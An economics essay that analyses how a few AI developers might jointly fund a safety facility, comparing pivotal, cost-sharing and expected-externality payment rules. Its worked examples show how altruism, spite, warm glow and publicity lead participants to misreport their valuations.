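Bierbrauer and Hellwig mention that charging people even when the good does not go ahead could shift the vote. If each party had to pay 5.1 if the facility was refused, C would vote for it, because paying 25 for something worth 20 loses it only 5. But a refusal would then waste 20.4 in total.

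Their result doesn't cover schemes that charge developers different shares, such as a levy based on revenue. It also assumes that colluders can't pay one another, and such payments might undermine even a vote. Still, it suggests that a scheme for a few developers who talk to one another shouldn't rely on exact valuations unless it has a way to stop them from coordinating their answers.

### Participants who can't pay what they claim

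Suppose A is a research charity that values the facility at 60 but has only 30 to spend. If it answered honestly, it would owe 40, which it could not pay. If the scheme limits claims to what participants can pay, A can claim only 30. The claims then total 90, and the facility does not go ahead even though it is worth 120 to the participants.

Letting participants claim more than they can pay is no better, because a company that can default on a large bill risks little by exaggerating. The scheme could ask each participant for a deposit equal to its claim or its cost share, whichever is larger, which would cover anything it could owe. The deposit would also make it inconvenient for A and B to claim 1,000 each, though both would get most of their money back.

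Valuations in dollars also depend on wealth. D might offer only 10 because it is poor, even if an accident would harm its people as much as anyone else. The mechanism would then give D's interests less weight. Unequal cost shares could reduce what D has to pay, but they wouldn't increase the weight of its answer.

The mechanism also gives participants little reason to work out what the good is worth to them. In the example, B gets the same outcome whether it answers 10 or 1,000, so it wouldn't pay for a careful study of its own risks. Tideman and Tullock acknowledge this weakness, which grows with the size of the group. *An experiment in the demand-revealing process* (Tideman, 1983) found that groups of 10 to 60 could use the procedure without much difficulty, although it took some time.

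### Shutting out those who refuse to pay

If the facility can keep its findings from non-payers, it can use a simpler rule, which economists call the Shapley value mechanism. The facility divides the cost equally among all participants, drops anyone whose valuation is below their share, and divides the cost again among those who remain. It repeats this until everyone left is willing to pay or nobody is left.

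| Cost | Round | Still in | Price each | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | A, B, C, D | 25 | C and D |
| 100 | 2 | A, B | 50 | B |
| 100 | 3 | A | 100 | A |
| 60 | 1 | A, B, C, D | 15 | D |
| 60 | 2 | A, B, C | 20 | Nobody |

At a cost of 100, everyone drops out in turn and the facility does not go ahead, although it is worth 120. At a cost of 60, A, B and C pay 20 each and D is excluded, which wastes the 10 that D would have gained.

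The rule is truthful because the price never falls from one round to the next. D drops out at 15 and can't get in later for less. It could stay in by claiming 15, but it would then pay 15 for something worth 10. A can't lower its price by claiming less, and would lose access if it claimed less than 20. The payments cover the cost exactly, and nobody pays more than it offered. Mazorra also says that no group can lie in a way that makes every member better off. However, the scheme can turn down facilities that are worth having.

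Mazorra measures this loss by adding the money spent on the good to the valuations of everyone who goes without it, and comparing the result with the lowest total possible. In the worst case, equal cost-sharing produces a total that is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

times the lowest possible, where n is the number of participants. For four participants that is about 2.08. It happens when a good costs 100 and is worth slightly less than 100, 50, 33.3 and 25 to the four of them. All four drop out of a project worth about 208. No other truthful rule that uses no randomness, covers the cost exactly and treats equal claims equally has a better worst case.

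The worst case is much larger if the good must be open to everyone or no one. A truthful rule that covers the cost and charges no participant more than that participant's claimed value can then do as badly as n − 1 + 1/n times the lowest total, or 3.25 times for four participants. Exclusion therefore helps get goods funded, even though it wastes some of their value.

Participants can manipulate this rule too by registering fake subscribers, though with less harm. Suppose the facility costs 100 and is worth 65 to A. If everyone registers once, it still isn't funded. If A instead registers as three subscribers that each report a value of 20, D drops out and the five remaining subscribers pay 20 each. A pays 60 in total and gains 5, B gains 10, and C breaks even.

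In effect, A has volunteered to pay a larger share. Mazorra proves that the worst case of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n still holds when participants use fake identities, provided that no one uses a strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. A rule that covered the cost and removed every reason to create fake identities would have a worst case of more than (n + 1)/2, which is 2.5 for four participants.

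For an AI facility, the rule would suit detailed reports that help subscribing developers, but it would be a poor way to fund urgent warnings about a shared weakness, because those need to reach every developer.

### Accepting honesty on average

The expected-externality scheme keeps the good open to everyone and balances the budget by accepting a weaker form of honesty. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet developed it in the 1970s, and Kenneth Arrow did so independently. It bases payments on the average effect of a participant's answer on the others, whereas the pivotal mechanism charges for the loss the answer actually causes them.

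Before anyone answers, the administrator and the participants have to agree on how likely each participant is to have each possible valuation. When participant A answers, the administrator works out how much the others would gain or lose on average from the decisions that A's answer would lead to. A receives the average gain or pays the average loss.

This amount depends on A's answer and the agreed probabilities, not on what B, C and D say, so they can split the payment to or from A among themselves without having any reason to change their answers. The administrator does the same for each participant. Every payment to one participant comes from the others, so no money is left over.

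Under this scheme, honesty is a participant's best strategy only on average, and only if the agreed probabilities are right. If A expects B to exaggerate, or knows something about C that the probabilities leave out, A may do better by lying.

That is a serious weakness for a new safety facility, because nobody has a long record of what developers would pay for shared evaluations, and each developer would have a reason to influence the agreed probabilities before the questions were asked. Bierbrauer and Hellwig argue that an administrator can't be expected to know what participants believe about one another, and shouldn't use a scheme that depends on that knowledge. C and D could still lose by taking part, so the scheme might have to be compulsory even though it balances the budget.

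## Whether answers stay truthful when safety is valued for moral reasons

The proof that honesty is best under the pivotal mechanism assumes that each participant cares only about its own payment and whether the facility goes ahead. Many who would pay for AI safety also care about other things. A founder may want to protect strangers, help a friend's company or see a rival lose money, and a government may want credit for its generosity. The proof holds under only some of these motives.

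In the earlier example with four parties, the facility costs 100 (all figures are in millions of dollars) and each party's share is 25. The net values are 35 for A, 5 for B, −5 for C and −15 for D. A pays an extra 15 because the facility would not go ahead without its answer.

### Caring about the result

Suppose only 5 of B's 30 is commercial value, and B would pay the other 25 because its founders think the facility will save lives. B's best answer is still 30, because B would rather go without the facility than pay more than that, and the proof doesn't depend on why B values it.

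B would lose by leaving out the moral part. If B claimed only 5, its reported net value would be −20, the total would be −5, and the facility would not go ahead. B would owe 15 for stopping it and end up 20 worse off than if it had answered honestly.

The moral part therefore decides whether the facility exists, and people disagree about whether it should. One argument for counting it is that B pays 25 for a commercial benefit of 5, so it backs its conviction with money. Another is that an administrator who wanted to ignore moral value would have to ask B how its 30 divides, and B would call all of it commercial. The people B wants to protect may also be unable to submit answers of their own, so B's concern may be the only way their safety gets counted.

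But the scheme gives more weight to the convictions of the rich, as it does to their other interests. It also has to count every kind of conviction. Suppose B's founders believed that official tests would make dangerous models look respectable, and would pay 25 to prevent that. B's net value would be 5 − 25 − 25, or −45, and B could stop the facility by paying a charge of 15.

Moral and commercial concern can be hard to tell apart. *No Man is an Island* (2011) warns against assuming that people who vote for the public interest are altruists, since they are members of the public and may expect to benefit. A developer may want the whole industry to be safe because it fears that a rival's accident would bring strict rules for everyone. The pivotal mechanism treats both motives alike, but a company motivated by fear of regulation may report valuing safety much less once the threat of regulation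 passes.

### Caring about somebody else's money

Daske and March (2024), in *Efficient incentives with social preferences*, describe altruism and spite as weights on other people's material payoffs. If B cares about A in this way, B tries to maximise

B's payoff + w × A's payoff,

where w is B's altruism weight. A's payoff depends on what A pays, and B's answer can change that.

Let w be 0.5, so B adds half of A's gain to its own. If everyone answers honestly, B gains 5 and A gains 20, which B counts as 5 + 10 = 15. Suppose B instead claims that the facility is worth 45 to it, a net value of 20. The net values of B, C and D now add up to zero, so the facility would go ahead without A's answer, and A's extra charge falls from $15 million to zero. B still pays only its $25 million share, so its own gain is still 5, but A now gains 35, and B counts the total as 5 + 17.5 = 22.5.

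The scheme is no longer truthful when B values the facility partly for A's sake, because B's best answer then depends on what D says. This is so even if B's honest answer is taken to be 22.5, which is B's own 5 plus half of A's 35, rather than 5. If the facility were worth nothing to D, D's net value would be −25, and A would still owe 7.5 after B stated 22.5. B could remove that charge by stating 30.

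*Greater Flexibility in Mechanism Design Through Altruism* (2022) makes the same point more generally: once players care about one another's outcomes, the standard truthful rules no longer apply directly. Daske and March cite proofs that when these concerns are private information, generally no rule can guarantee that honest participants will never regret their honesty, whatever the others turn out to want.

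B's exaggeration is risky if B is unsure of A's valuation. Suppose the facility is worth only 30 to A. The four valuations then add up to 90, so the facility should not go ahead, but B's claim of 45 gets it built anyway. B owes an extra 15 and loses 10 overall, while A gains 5. Whether B takes the risk depends on how much it cares about A.

| B's altruism weight | B's benefit from exaggerating if A's valuation is 60 | B's loss if it is 30 | B exaggerates if the chance of 30 is below |
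|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 9.75 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 50% |

If B is only mildly altruistic, it could also exaggerate by less. While A owes an extra charge, each million B adds to its claim saves A a million, and a small exaggeration rarely changes the decision. Slight concern for others is therefore more likely to lead to slight overstatement than to complete honesty.

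In the original case, the lie hurts nobody in the group, because A's 15 would have gone to outsiders. The harm is that the administrator can no longer trust the answers. If A and B both exaggerate for each other's sake, neither pays an extra charge, just as if they had colluded. An investigator could not tell from the answers alone which had happened, and might find no secret agreement, because friends don't need one.

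### Wanting a rival to lose

Suppose B competes with A and wants A to lose money. B can claim that the facility is worth only 11 to it, a net value of −14. The total is then 1, which is still positive, so the facility goes ahead and B pays its usual 25. But B, C and D now appear to lose 34 between them, so A's extra charge rises from 15 to 34, and A pays 59 in all for a facility worth 60 to it.

This lie is riskier than a friend's exaggeration. If the facility were worth 58 to A instead of 60, the total would be −1 and B's lie would have stopped the project. B would owe 13 and lose its own gain of 5. A more cautious rival could state −5, which raises A's charge to 25 and is safe as long as A's valuation is at least 50. Developers that compete for the same customers and staff may know enough about one another to judge whether such a lie is safe.

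Some participants might be friendly to one party and hostile to another. *Social Preferences and Voting* (2008) describes an experiment by Bolton and Ockenfels in which groups of three chose by vote between equal payoffs and an unequal division of a larger total. Voters cared more about equality than about the size of the total. In the four-party example, honest answers leave A 20 ahead and D 15 behind. If C dislikes that gap, it can state −24 instead of −5, which raises A's charge to 34 and leaves A only 1 ahead. D receives none of the extra charge, so C narrows the gap only by making the group poorer.

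### Counting the same benefit twice

A different facility might also cost 100 but be worth only 15 to each of the four parties, or 60 in all, so it isn't worth building. But if each party adds half of the benefit to the other three, which is 22.5, each claims 37.5, for a total of 150. The facility is then built, and each party pays 25 for something worth 15 to itself.

The parties have added one another's benefits but not one another's costs. If each gave half weight to the others' whole payoffs, it would also subtract half of what they pay. With n parties who all give one another the weight w, the total is

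(1 + w × (n − 1)) × (benefits − costs) = 2.5 × (60 − 100) = −100.

If the parties care about both the benefits and the costs to others, the loss feels 2.5 times as large but can't become a gain. If they care only about the benefits to others, the sum becomes 2.5 × 60 − 100 = 50, and any facility worth more than 40 appears to justify a cost of 100.

Economists worked this out while studying how to value safety and the environment. In work from 1982 and 2006, Theodore Bergstrom showed that if people care about others' welfare as those others see it, the test for a public project is usually the same as in a selfish society, which is whether the benefits each person values for their own sake add up to at least the cost. In 1993, Paul Milgrom made a related objection to surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect nature. He argued that if the answers include sympathy for other users,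 adding them up counts those users' benefits more than once.

Michael Jones-Lee, who studied the value of preventing deaths, found an exception in 1991. Suppose D values the original facility at 10 and has to pay 25. If B cares about D's welfare, it counts a loss of 15. If B cares only about D's safety, it counts the benefit but not the payment. Jones-Lee concluded that people's willingness to pay for others' safety should count in full only when their concern for others is limited to safety.

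In that case, the claims of 37.5 would be right. Each party would pay 25 for a facility it values at 37.5, with 15 from its own benefit and 22.5 from its concern for the others' safety, so everyone would be glad it was built. The same four answers can therefore justify either building the facility or refusing to, depending on how the parties feel about what the others pay.

A designer could test this by asking B whether it would rather spend $1 million on D's safety or give D the money to spend freely. If B cares about D's welfare, it will prefer to give cash whenever D values the safety at less than $1 million. If B cares only about safety, it will choose safety however much D wants the money.

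The formula assumes that everyone cares equally about everyone else. When concern is uneven, a decision that loses money for the group could still please all its members. Daske and March show that this can't happen if the weight each party puts on any other's gains and losses, whether positive or negative, is smaller in size than 1/(2n − 3), which is 0.2 for four parties. Suppose a bad decision costs the biggest loser an amount L. At worst, two others also lose L and the fourth gains 3L. If the biggest loser dislikes the other two losers and likes the winner, those changes are worth at most w × 5L to it, where w is the size of its largest weight. With w below 0.2, that is less than L, so the biggest loser still objects.

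Members of the public outside the scheme don't submit answers or pay shares, so counting their safety doesn't duplicate their answers or overlook their payments. But several participants may count the same people. If the facility gives the public 40 of benefit and all four parties give that half weight, they add a total of 80 to their claims. Parties that care only about safety would willingly pay that much. Parties that care about the public's welfare could do twice as much good by giving the public the 80 in cash.

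The administrator of a scheme should at least specify whether participants should count the benefit to others. If the question is only "What is the facility worth to you?", some participants may include that benefit and some may leave it out, and the administrator would then be adding up answers to two different questions.

### Satisfaction from paying

Giving for the warm glow differs from giving for the sake of the people helped. Friedman's *More on Altruism* recounts an argument by Howard Margolis that separates the two. A person who earns $100,000 and gives $10,000 to the Red Cross then gets a $10,000 raise. If the Red Cross divides its money among 10,000 people, another $1,000 gives each of them only ten cents. They still need help almost as much as before, so a donor who cared only about them would keep giving until almost the whole raise was gone. Real donors don't do this, so most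 of them must have some other reason to give.

Suppose each dollar A pays gives it back 25 cents' worth of satisfaction. Paying a dollar then feels like paying 75 cents, so the most A would pay for a facility worth 60 is

60 / 0.75 = 80.

A's honest answer is 80, and answering honestly is still its best strategy. A's actual bill is 40, but paying it feels like paying 30, so A comes out 30 ahead instead of 20.

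The higher answer can change the decision. Suppose the facility is worth 60 to A, 15 to B, 10 to C and nothing to D, for a total of 85. If A claims 80 instead, the total rises to 105 and the facility goes ahead. A pays 75, but this feels like 56.25, which is less than 60, so A is content. The other three lose 50 between them, and A's extra charge of 50 doesn't go to them. A's satisfaction probably doesn't justify their loss, because A could get the same satisfaction by giving to something else.

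Warm glow can give opponents of the facility a reason to overstate its value to them. If D feels the same glow, it would pay at most 13.3 for a facility worth 10, so its honest net value after its 25 share of the cost is about −11.7. Suppose the other three parties' net values add up to 10. If D answers honestly, the facility is stopped and D owes a charge of 10 for blocking it. If D lets the facility go ahead, it pays 25, receives 10 of benefit and feels 6.25 of glow, for a loss of only 8.75. A charge for blocking a safety facility probably gives nobody a glow, so D would do better to claim a net value slightly higher than its true one. With warm glow, the proof of honesty holds only if every payment the scheme can demand feels equally good.

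### Answering in public

A participant whose answer won't change the decision can also use that answer to look generous. If the administrator publishes the answers, B could claim a value of 100 to appear committed to safety and still pay only its share of 25.

If several parties do this, they may buy a facility that isn't worth its cost. Suppose it is worth 40 to A, 20 to B, 15 to C and 5 to D, or 80 in all. A answers honestly, but the other three each publicly claim 30. The claims add up to 130, so the facility goes ahead and everyone pays 25. B, C and D lose 5, 10 and 20. Any one of them could have answered honestly without changing the result, so each was right to think that its own exaggeration made no difference.

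Keeping the answers secret removes the publicity but may encourage hostility. In a 1993 book about elections, Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argued that low-stakes votes encourage "extremes of expression, both altruistic and malicious" (reprinted in DBx, 2019, *Quotation of the Day*). They added that secrecy might favour the malicious kind. A developer that wanted to raise A's charge by stating −14 would prefer a secret answer. An administrator could publish the answers after a few years, when they would bring less publicity but could still embarrass a spiteful rival.

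An election is an extreme case, though, because a single vote almost never changes the result. With four participants, B's answer might change the decision. Suppose B thinks the publicity from doubling its claim from 30 to 60 is worth $200,000. If the exaggeration changed the decision, B would lose up to $30 million, or $15 million on average if every amount is equally likely. B should then answer honestly if the chance of changing the decision is more than about 1.3%. B is most tempted to exaggerate when it can predict the others' answers and see that its own won't affect the decision.

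### Refusing to name a price, and lacking the money to pay it

Some participants may refuse to answer because they think it wrong to put a price on lives. If B leaves the form blank because it considers safety too important to price, and the administrator records a valuation of zero, B's net value is −25 and the total falls to −10. The facility does not go ahead, and B owes 15 for stopping it.

Treating the refusal as an unlimited claim is no better. Suppose the facility's cost rises to 1,000. Each share would be 250, and A, C and D would lose 660 between them. B's unlimited claim would get the facility built, and B would owe 910, which is its own share plus the others' loss. B would probably be unwilling to pay that much, which would mean its claim had a limit after all. Researchers who run surveys about protecting nature often exclude such "protest" answers. That seems sensible here too,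 provided the administrator decides in advance whether a party that gives no answer still has to pay its share.

A participant may also be unable to afford an honest answer. *Some Limitations of Demand Revealing Processes* lists the danger of bankrupting some participants as one of five defects of the approach. If A can pay only 35 and limits its claim to that, the claims add up to 95 and the facility does not go ahead.

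B could reverse the decision by claiming 35 instead of 30, which brings the claims to exactly 100. A and B each change the decision, so each owes an extra 10 and pays 35 in all. A can afford that and gains 25, while B loses 5. If B's altruism weight for A is more than 0.2, its concern for A's money will lead it to lie, and the lie will produce the right decision.

### The argument over altruism and demand revealing

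Economists argued about these motives soon after the pivotal mechanism became well known. Margolis published a thought experiment about demand-revealing mechanisms in 1982. Brubaker (1983) replied in *On the Margolis ‘thought experiment,’ and the applicability of demand-revealing mechanisms*, which considered whether such mechanisms suit decisions by large groups.

Which motives are likely to make people lie depends on the size of the group. Suppose one person in a large city has a one-in-10,000 chance of changing a decision, and a dishonest answer would then cost them $1,000. The expected cost of lying is ten cents, so a small wish to look generous or express anger could easily outweigh it. Any extra charge is also likely to be small for everyone in the city, so there is little reason to lie to help or hurt a neighbour. With four developers, each could lose substantial money by lying, but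 one developer's answer can change another's bill by tens of millions of dollars, so friendship and rivalry are the greater danger.

Tullock rejected the view that the mechanism leaves no room for altruism. According to Charles Rowley's introduction to Tullock's *The Economics of Politics* (2005), Tullock argued that what people would pay for a public good already reflects both their selfish and altruistic preferences. This is correct for B's 25 of moral value, but it doesn't solve the problem of A's charge, because B's wish to save A $15 million isn't part of what B would pay for the facility.

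Tullock also held that people are selfish 95% of the time. According to Liberty Fund (2017), he pointed out that they give at most about 5% of their income to causes beyond their own interests and families. If we read this as an altruism weight of 0.05, the problem becomes smaller but doesn't disappear. B would still value saving A $15 million at $750,000, and the lie would cost B nothing if B knew the others' answers. But the table of weights suggests that a 7% chance that A's valuation is only $30 million would be enough to deter a lie that large.

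An average may also be a poor guide to the people who would take part. Someone who is selfish 95% of the time may be generous the other 5%, and safety may be the kind of issue on which they are generous. Munger (2011), in *Self-Interest and Public Interest*, accepts evidence that the public, politicians and officials are often public-spirited, though he doesn't think it invalidates theories based on self-interest. A designer needs to know only that the scheme's few participants might care about one another's money, not how selfish people are in general.

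In reply to other criticisms, Tideman and Tullock said that demand revealing should be judged against real alternatives, all of which are open to free-riding or manipulation. That is reasonable, but the result may differ between groups. Under equal shares with a majority vote, for example, B cannot change A's bill without changing the decision.

### Whose motives a company's answer expresses

Companies don't have feelings, so "B cares about A" has to mean that someone who influences B's answer cares about A. Suppose A's finance department thinks the facility is worth 38, its founders think 60 and its safety team thinks 90. If the finance department answers, the claims add up to 98 and the facility does not go ahead. If the founders or the safety team answer, it does. The mechanism gives A a reason to report its valuation honestly, but it doesn't determine which of the three numbers is A's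 valuation.

The person who answers may not bear the cost. The safety team would use the facility's findings but would not pay for them, so it has little reason to keep its answer low. An executive might enjoy the praise for a generous claim while the shareholders paid for it. The warm-glow calculation for A gave a ceiling of 80 because A felt 75 cents of every dollar it paid. Someone who feels none of the cost is limited only by the budget the board allows.

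An investor that owns parts of both A and B would want B to reduce A's extra charge, and could ask B to exaggerate for purely financial reasons. If a company is suing a competitor or losing staff to it, its managers may want the competitor to lose money even when their own shareholders would gain nothing. In D's case, a minister answers on behalf of taxpayers and may care about them, about voters' approval or about attracting A's next data centre.

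A scheme could require each participant's board, or a government's finance ministry, to approve its answer. Whoever sets the number would then be more likely to bear the cost. But the number might leave out moral value that the founders would gladly have paid for, since a board may think a commercial figure is safer to defend. The administrator should therefore ask for a short written account of what the number includes. This won't prevent lying, but it would reveal honest differences in how participants read the question.

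A company's past spending is a rough check on the moral value it claims. A company that claims $25 million of moral value but has never given money to similar work deserves some suspicion. But a sincere company may have given nothing to voluntary funds because it expected others to pay. The check also works badly for new companies.

| Motive | Effect on the answer | Effect on the decision | Warning signs |
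|---|---|---|---|
| Caring about the result | Honesty stays best | Moral value may decide it | A claim far above any plausible commercial benefit |
| Caring about another party's money | Overstatement | Usually too favourable to building | Shared investors or founders; claims that rise when a partner expects a large charge |
| Wanting a rival to lose | Understatement | The facility may fail by accident | Totals that repeatedly land just above zero |
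| Adding others' benefits but not their costs | Higher claims, which are right only if the concern is for safety alone | May approve facilities that leave everyone worse off | Claims that rise as more parties join |
| Warm glow | A higher honest claim; opponents may shade theirs | Favours whoever enjoys paying | More interest in the size of the contribution than in the findings |
| Reputation | Overstatement in public | Too favourable to building | Press releases about claims; lower figures in private |
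| Refusal to price safety | No answer, or an unlimited one | Depends on how the administrator records it | Blank forms; statements that no cost is too high |
| Limited budget | Understatement | Worthwhile facilities fail | A claim equal to the money available |
| Answering with somebody else's money | Depends on who answers | Unpredictable | Large changes when another department takes over |

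## Payment rules that withstand concern for others, and what experiments show

A developer can use its answer to help a friend or hurt a rival only if the answer changes what the other ends up with. The main fix is to set payments so that, on average, a developer's answer doesn't change what others end up with. The developer may care about them as much as before, but it no longer has a reason to lie to help or hurt them.

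### An example with two developers

Suppose two developers are considering a joint facility and have agreed how to split its cost. The facility's net value to each developer is either +10 or −6 million dollars, with equal chance, and only that developer knows which. The facility should go ahead unless both values are −6, because 10 and −6 add up to 4.

A developer that states +10 receives 2 from the other, and one that states −6 receives 5. As in any expected-externality scheme, each payment equals the other developer's average gain from the decisions that the answer leads to. If one developer states +10, the facility always goes ahead, and the other gains 10 or loses 6, an average gain of 2. If it states −6, the facility goes ahead only when the other's value is +10, so the other gains 10 or nothing, an average of 5.

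| Honest answers | Facility | Payment after netting | Final results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both +10 | Goes ahead | None | 10 each |
| One +10, one −6 | Goes ahead | The first pays the second 3 | 7 and −3 |
| Both −6 | Does not go ahead | None | 0 each |

Honesty is best on average for developers with either value. A developer with +10 expects 8.5 if it is honest. If it states −6 instead, it gets 13 when the other developer states +10 and nothing otherwise, an average of 6.5. A developer with −6 expects to lose 1.5 if it is honest and 7.5 if it states +10.

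If a developer states +10, the other developer ends up with 10 or −3, and if it states −6, the other ends up with 7 or 0. The average is 3.5 either way. A developer with altruism weight w therefore adds w × 3.5 to its own average result whatever it states, so neither altruism nor spite changes its best answer.

A developer whose value is −6 expects to lose 1.5 by joining the scheme, so it would stay out unless its altruism weight were at least 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. Both developers would sign before learning their own values, because each then expects to gain 3.5.

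The payments also depend on the agreed probabilities. Suppose a developer with +10 thinks the other also has +10 with probability p. Honesty brings it 7 + 3p and understatement brings it 13p, so even a selfish developer will lie if p is above 70%. Spite with a weight of −0.5 lowers that threshold to about 65%, and altruism with a weight of 0.5 raises it to about 79%. Small errors in the probabilities do no harm here, but large ones again give selfish developers a reason to lie and let social motives affect what developers report.

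### Why rules for selfish participants invite revenge

Altruism and spite are fixed attitudes, but people also respond to how others treat them. *Mechanism Design and Intentions* (Bierbrauer and Netzer, 2016) studies participants who will give up money to reward kindness or punish unkindness.

Participants who care about others can easily disrupt a payment rule designed for selfish ones. In one example, a seller's cost is $0 or $80 and a buyer's valuation is $20 or $100, each equally likely. The rule arranges every worthwhile trade with the smallest possible subsidy, $2.50 to each side. The price is $25, $50 or $75, depending on what the buyer and seller report.

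A buyer with the high valuation expects to gain $40 whether it reports that valuation or the low one, so a selfish buyer has no reason to lie. But the lie cuts the seller's expected gain from $25 to $15, so a buyer who resents the seller can punish it at no cost. The buyer has a reason for resentment, because a seller who answers honestly is maximising its own profit when it could have been more generous. Cutting a subsidy to the minimum tends to create this kind of opportunity, because it leaves participants with only just enough reason to be honest.

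Bierbrauer and Netzer call the remedy the insurance property, which requires that each participant's expected result not depend on the other's valuation. They prove that if a rule has this property, and honesty is best on average for selfish participants, honesty remains an equilibrium however strongly people feel about one another's intentions. Participants cannot affect each other's expected results, so they have no grounds for gratitude or resentment. The two-developer scheme has the property. With more than two participants, the standard expected-externality scheme has it only under an extra symmetry condition.

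A designer who knows how strongly participants reciprocate could go further and exploit that motive by giving each participant an option to take money from the others. If nobody used it, participants would regard one another's restraint as kindness, and this goodwill could make them willing to join and to answer honestly. The scheme works only if the designer can rule out selfish participants, who would take the money. Few funders would want to rely on that assumption with competing companies.

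### How three or more might join freely

Daske and March deal with both remaining problems, larger groups and reluctant participants. They apply the two-developer payments separately to every pair in the group, so social motives do not affect developers' answers about the facility, and this does not require symmetry. They then add a second set of payments, unrelated to the facility, that makes taking part attractive.

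In an example of the second set, two players are each equally likely to be selfish or to have an altruism weight of 0.5. If both say they are selfish, each pays $1. If both say they are altruistic, each receives $1. If their answers differ, the one who says they are altruistic pays the other $2.

A selfish player gains 50 cents on average by answering honestly. An honest altruist loses 50 cents on average but brings the other player $1.50. The altruist values that gain at 75 cents, so it comes out 25 cents ahead. If it claimed to be selfish, it would gain 50 cents but cost the other player $1.50, leaving it 25 cents behind. Both types therefore want to play and to answer honestly.

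The payments between the two players don't always add up to zero, so a third participant covers the difference. It would otherwise only break even on average, so each player pays it a fee of 10 cents to give it a reason to take part. The altruist still gains 10 cents after subtracting its own fee and half of the other player's. All three expect to be better off, although the game creates no money.

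The same method can't work with only two participants. Each values a dollar for itself more than a dollar for the other, so each would need to expect to gain money. But they can't both gain from the payments if everything one receives comes from the other.

Daske and March prove that any group of three or more can scale up such a game until everyone prefers to join. Their result covers any fixed alternative to joining, so in theory the game could attract even a party that would otherwise benefit from the facility without paying. The game leads to the right decision, balances the budget and makes honesty the best choice on average, so it comes close to passing all four tests for a funding scheme.

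Scaling the game up to offset a large loss makes some of its payments much larger than that loss. Suppose an altruistic developer expects to lose $1.5 million from the main scheme. Raising the 10-cent gain to $1.5 million means multiplying every amount in the game by 15 million. The altruist might then have to pay a selfish developer $30 million, plus a fee of $1.5 million. If both players were altruists, the third participant would owe $27 million after collecting its fees. A board unwilling to lose $1.5 million on a safety facility is unlikely to accept the risk of these larger losses.

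Daske and March acknowledge that limits on what participants can pay restrict the method. Narrowing the range of possible altruism weights doesn't solve this, because the players then gain less from the game and the game needs more scaling.

The method also moves money from those who care about others to those who care least. Altruists accept this because they value what the selfish receive. A safety fund would still find it awkward to explain why the developer that cared least about the others had received a large payment from one that cared more. By the same reasoning, an outsider could run such a game and keep the fees, which is why Daske and March call it a "money pump".

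A milder version already exists at fundraisers. Daske and March give the example of a school event that raises money for a new basketball court and awards a prize for the best-dressed guest. The contest is unrelated to the court, but it gives guests who enjoy competing a reason to come, and once there they are expected to donate.

If everyone's social preferences are known, a designer could use threats instead. Suppose each of three participants gives one of the others a weight of 0.2 and the remaining one 0.1. The designer could require that if a participant refuses to join, the one it likes more must pay $15 million to the one it likes less. Refusing would feel like losing $1.5 million. But the designer would need the power to impose such a rule, and participants who expected it could refuse to agree to it beforehand.

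### What these schemes assume

| Assumption | Why it is hard to meet with a few AI developers |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows the chances of each valuation, and roughly how much altruism varies | There is no long record of answers, and each developer gains by influencing the estimates |
| One participant's valuation says nothing about another's | The same accident or new law can change all of them at once |
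| Payments can be as large as the scheme requires | Boards and finance ministries set limits |
| Altruism weights stay above −1/(n − 1) and below 1, where n is the number of participants | Some rivals may be more hostile than that |
| Participants see one another's full results afterwards | The value of avoiding an accident is uncertain and often confidential |
| Participants don't mind risk | A small developer may not survive a large loss |

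Independence may be the hardest of these to defend. A serious incident that makes one developer value a response team more will probably make its competitors value it more too. In the two-developer example, suppose a developer whose valuation is +10 can infer an 80% chance that the other's is also +10. It can then expect 9.4 if it reports honestly and 10.4 if it understates its valuation, so it will lie even if it cares only about its own payoff. An administrator could recalculate the payments to account for related valuations, but would need to know how closely they were related.

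The limits on altruism are fairly wide. For four participants, the lower limit is −1/3. A developer falls below it if it would spend $1 million to cost a rival $2 million. That seems extreme for a company, though perhaps less so for one that expects the rival's loss to bring it customers.

Concern for others also has to cover the side payments, not just the facility. Daske and March note that some recent experiments find people applying their concern more narrowly. In the two-developer example, an altruist that ignored side payments would think stating −6 brought the other developer 5 on average and stating +10 brought it only 2. If the altruist's own value was +10, it would understate that value if its altruism weight was above two-thirds.

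### Honesty whatever the others say

A stricter rule would protect honesty in every case instead of on average, and one exists for the two developers. They make no side payments if the facility goes ahead. If both state −6, it does not go ahead and each pays 6. A developer with +10 then gains 10 and one with −6 loses 6, whatever the other says. Neither can help or hurt the other by lying, and neither can gain by it, even after seeing the other's answer.

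The scheme avoids building an unwanted facility but then charges 12, so each developer ends up exactly where it would have been if nobody had asked and the facility had always gone ahead. Without outside money, no rule that gives the same protection and makes the same decisions can leave the two developers better off in total.

Even this rule works only because each developer has just two possible valuations. With a continuous range, a slightly higher valuation is worth more to a developer when the facility goes ahead than when it doesn't. If whether it goes ahead depended on the other developer's answer, so would the first developer's result. A rule this strict would therefore have to ignore the answers altogether.

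Zik (2020) proves that, in the environments the paper covers, no deterministic rule (one without lotteries) is robust both to social preferences and to what participants know about one another's payoffs. A levy fixed in advance avoids this problem only because participants don't report valuations. A designer who wants useful reports from participants with private social motives may have to accept honesty on average and the assumptions that come with it.

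### When altruism makes the designer's job easier

Concern for others can also reduce the payment needed. In the four-party example, the pivotal mechanism charges A 15 because the facility costs the other three that much. If A already counted half of their loss as its own, a charge of 7.5 would be enough to make it take their full loss into account. This would also halve the money left over.

*Greater Flexibility in Mechanism Design Through Altruism* shows that smaller payments are enough to keep altruistic participants honest, and that returning some of the money can reduce the payments further. Its rule can fund a public project even when participants are only moderately altruistic, which is impossible in the standard model, where participants are selfish.

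The saving is risky if the administrator misjudges the altruism. Suppose A's real weight is 0.2 and the administrator still charges 7.5. A counts 3 of the others' loss, so it will support the facility whenever its own net value is above 10.5. For any value between 10.5 and 15, the facility goes ahead even though the group loses overall.

Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, reach a much bleaker conclusion about a different kind of altruism, in which each participant's opponents jointly do the best they can for that participant, rather than each adding a share of others' gains to their own. This leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it makes institutions harder to design. If participants may rank the options in any order, the only workable rule that never picks an option when everyone prefers another is to let one fixed participant decide.

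For example, a rule under which one participant chooses who will decide can work for three or more selfish people but not for these altruists. It fails for the altruists because each participant's opponents protect its interests, and a rule that has to work for every set of preferences can't preserve all those protections at once.

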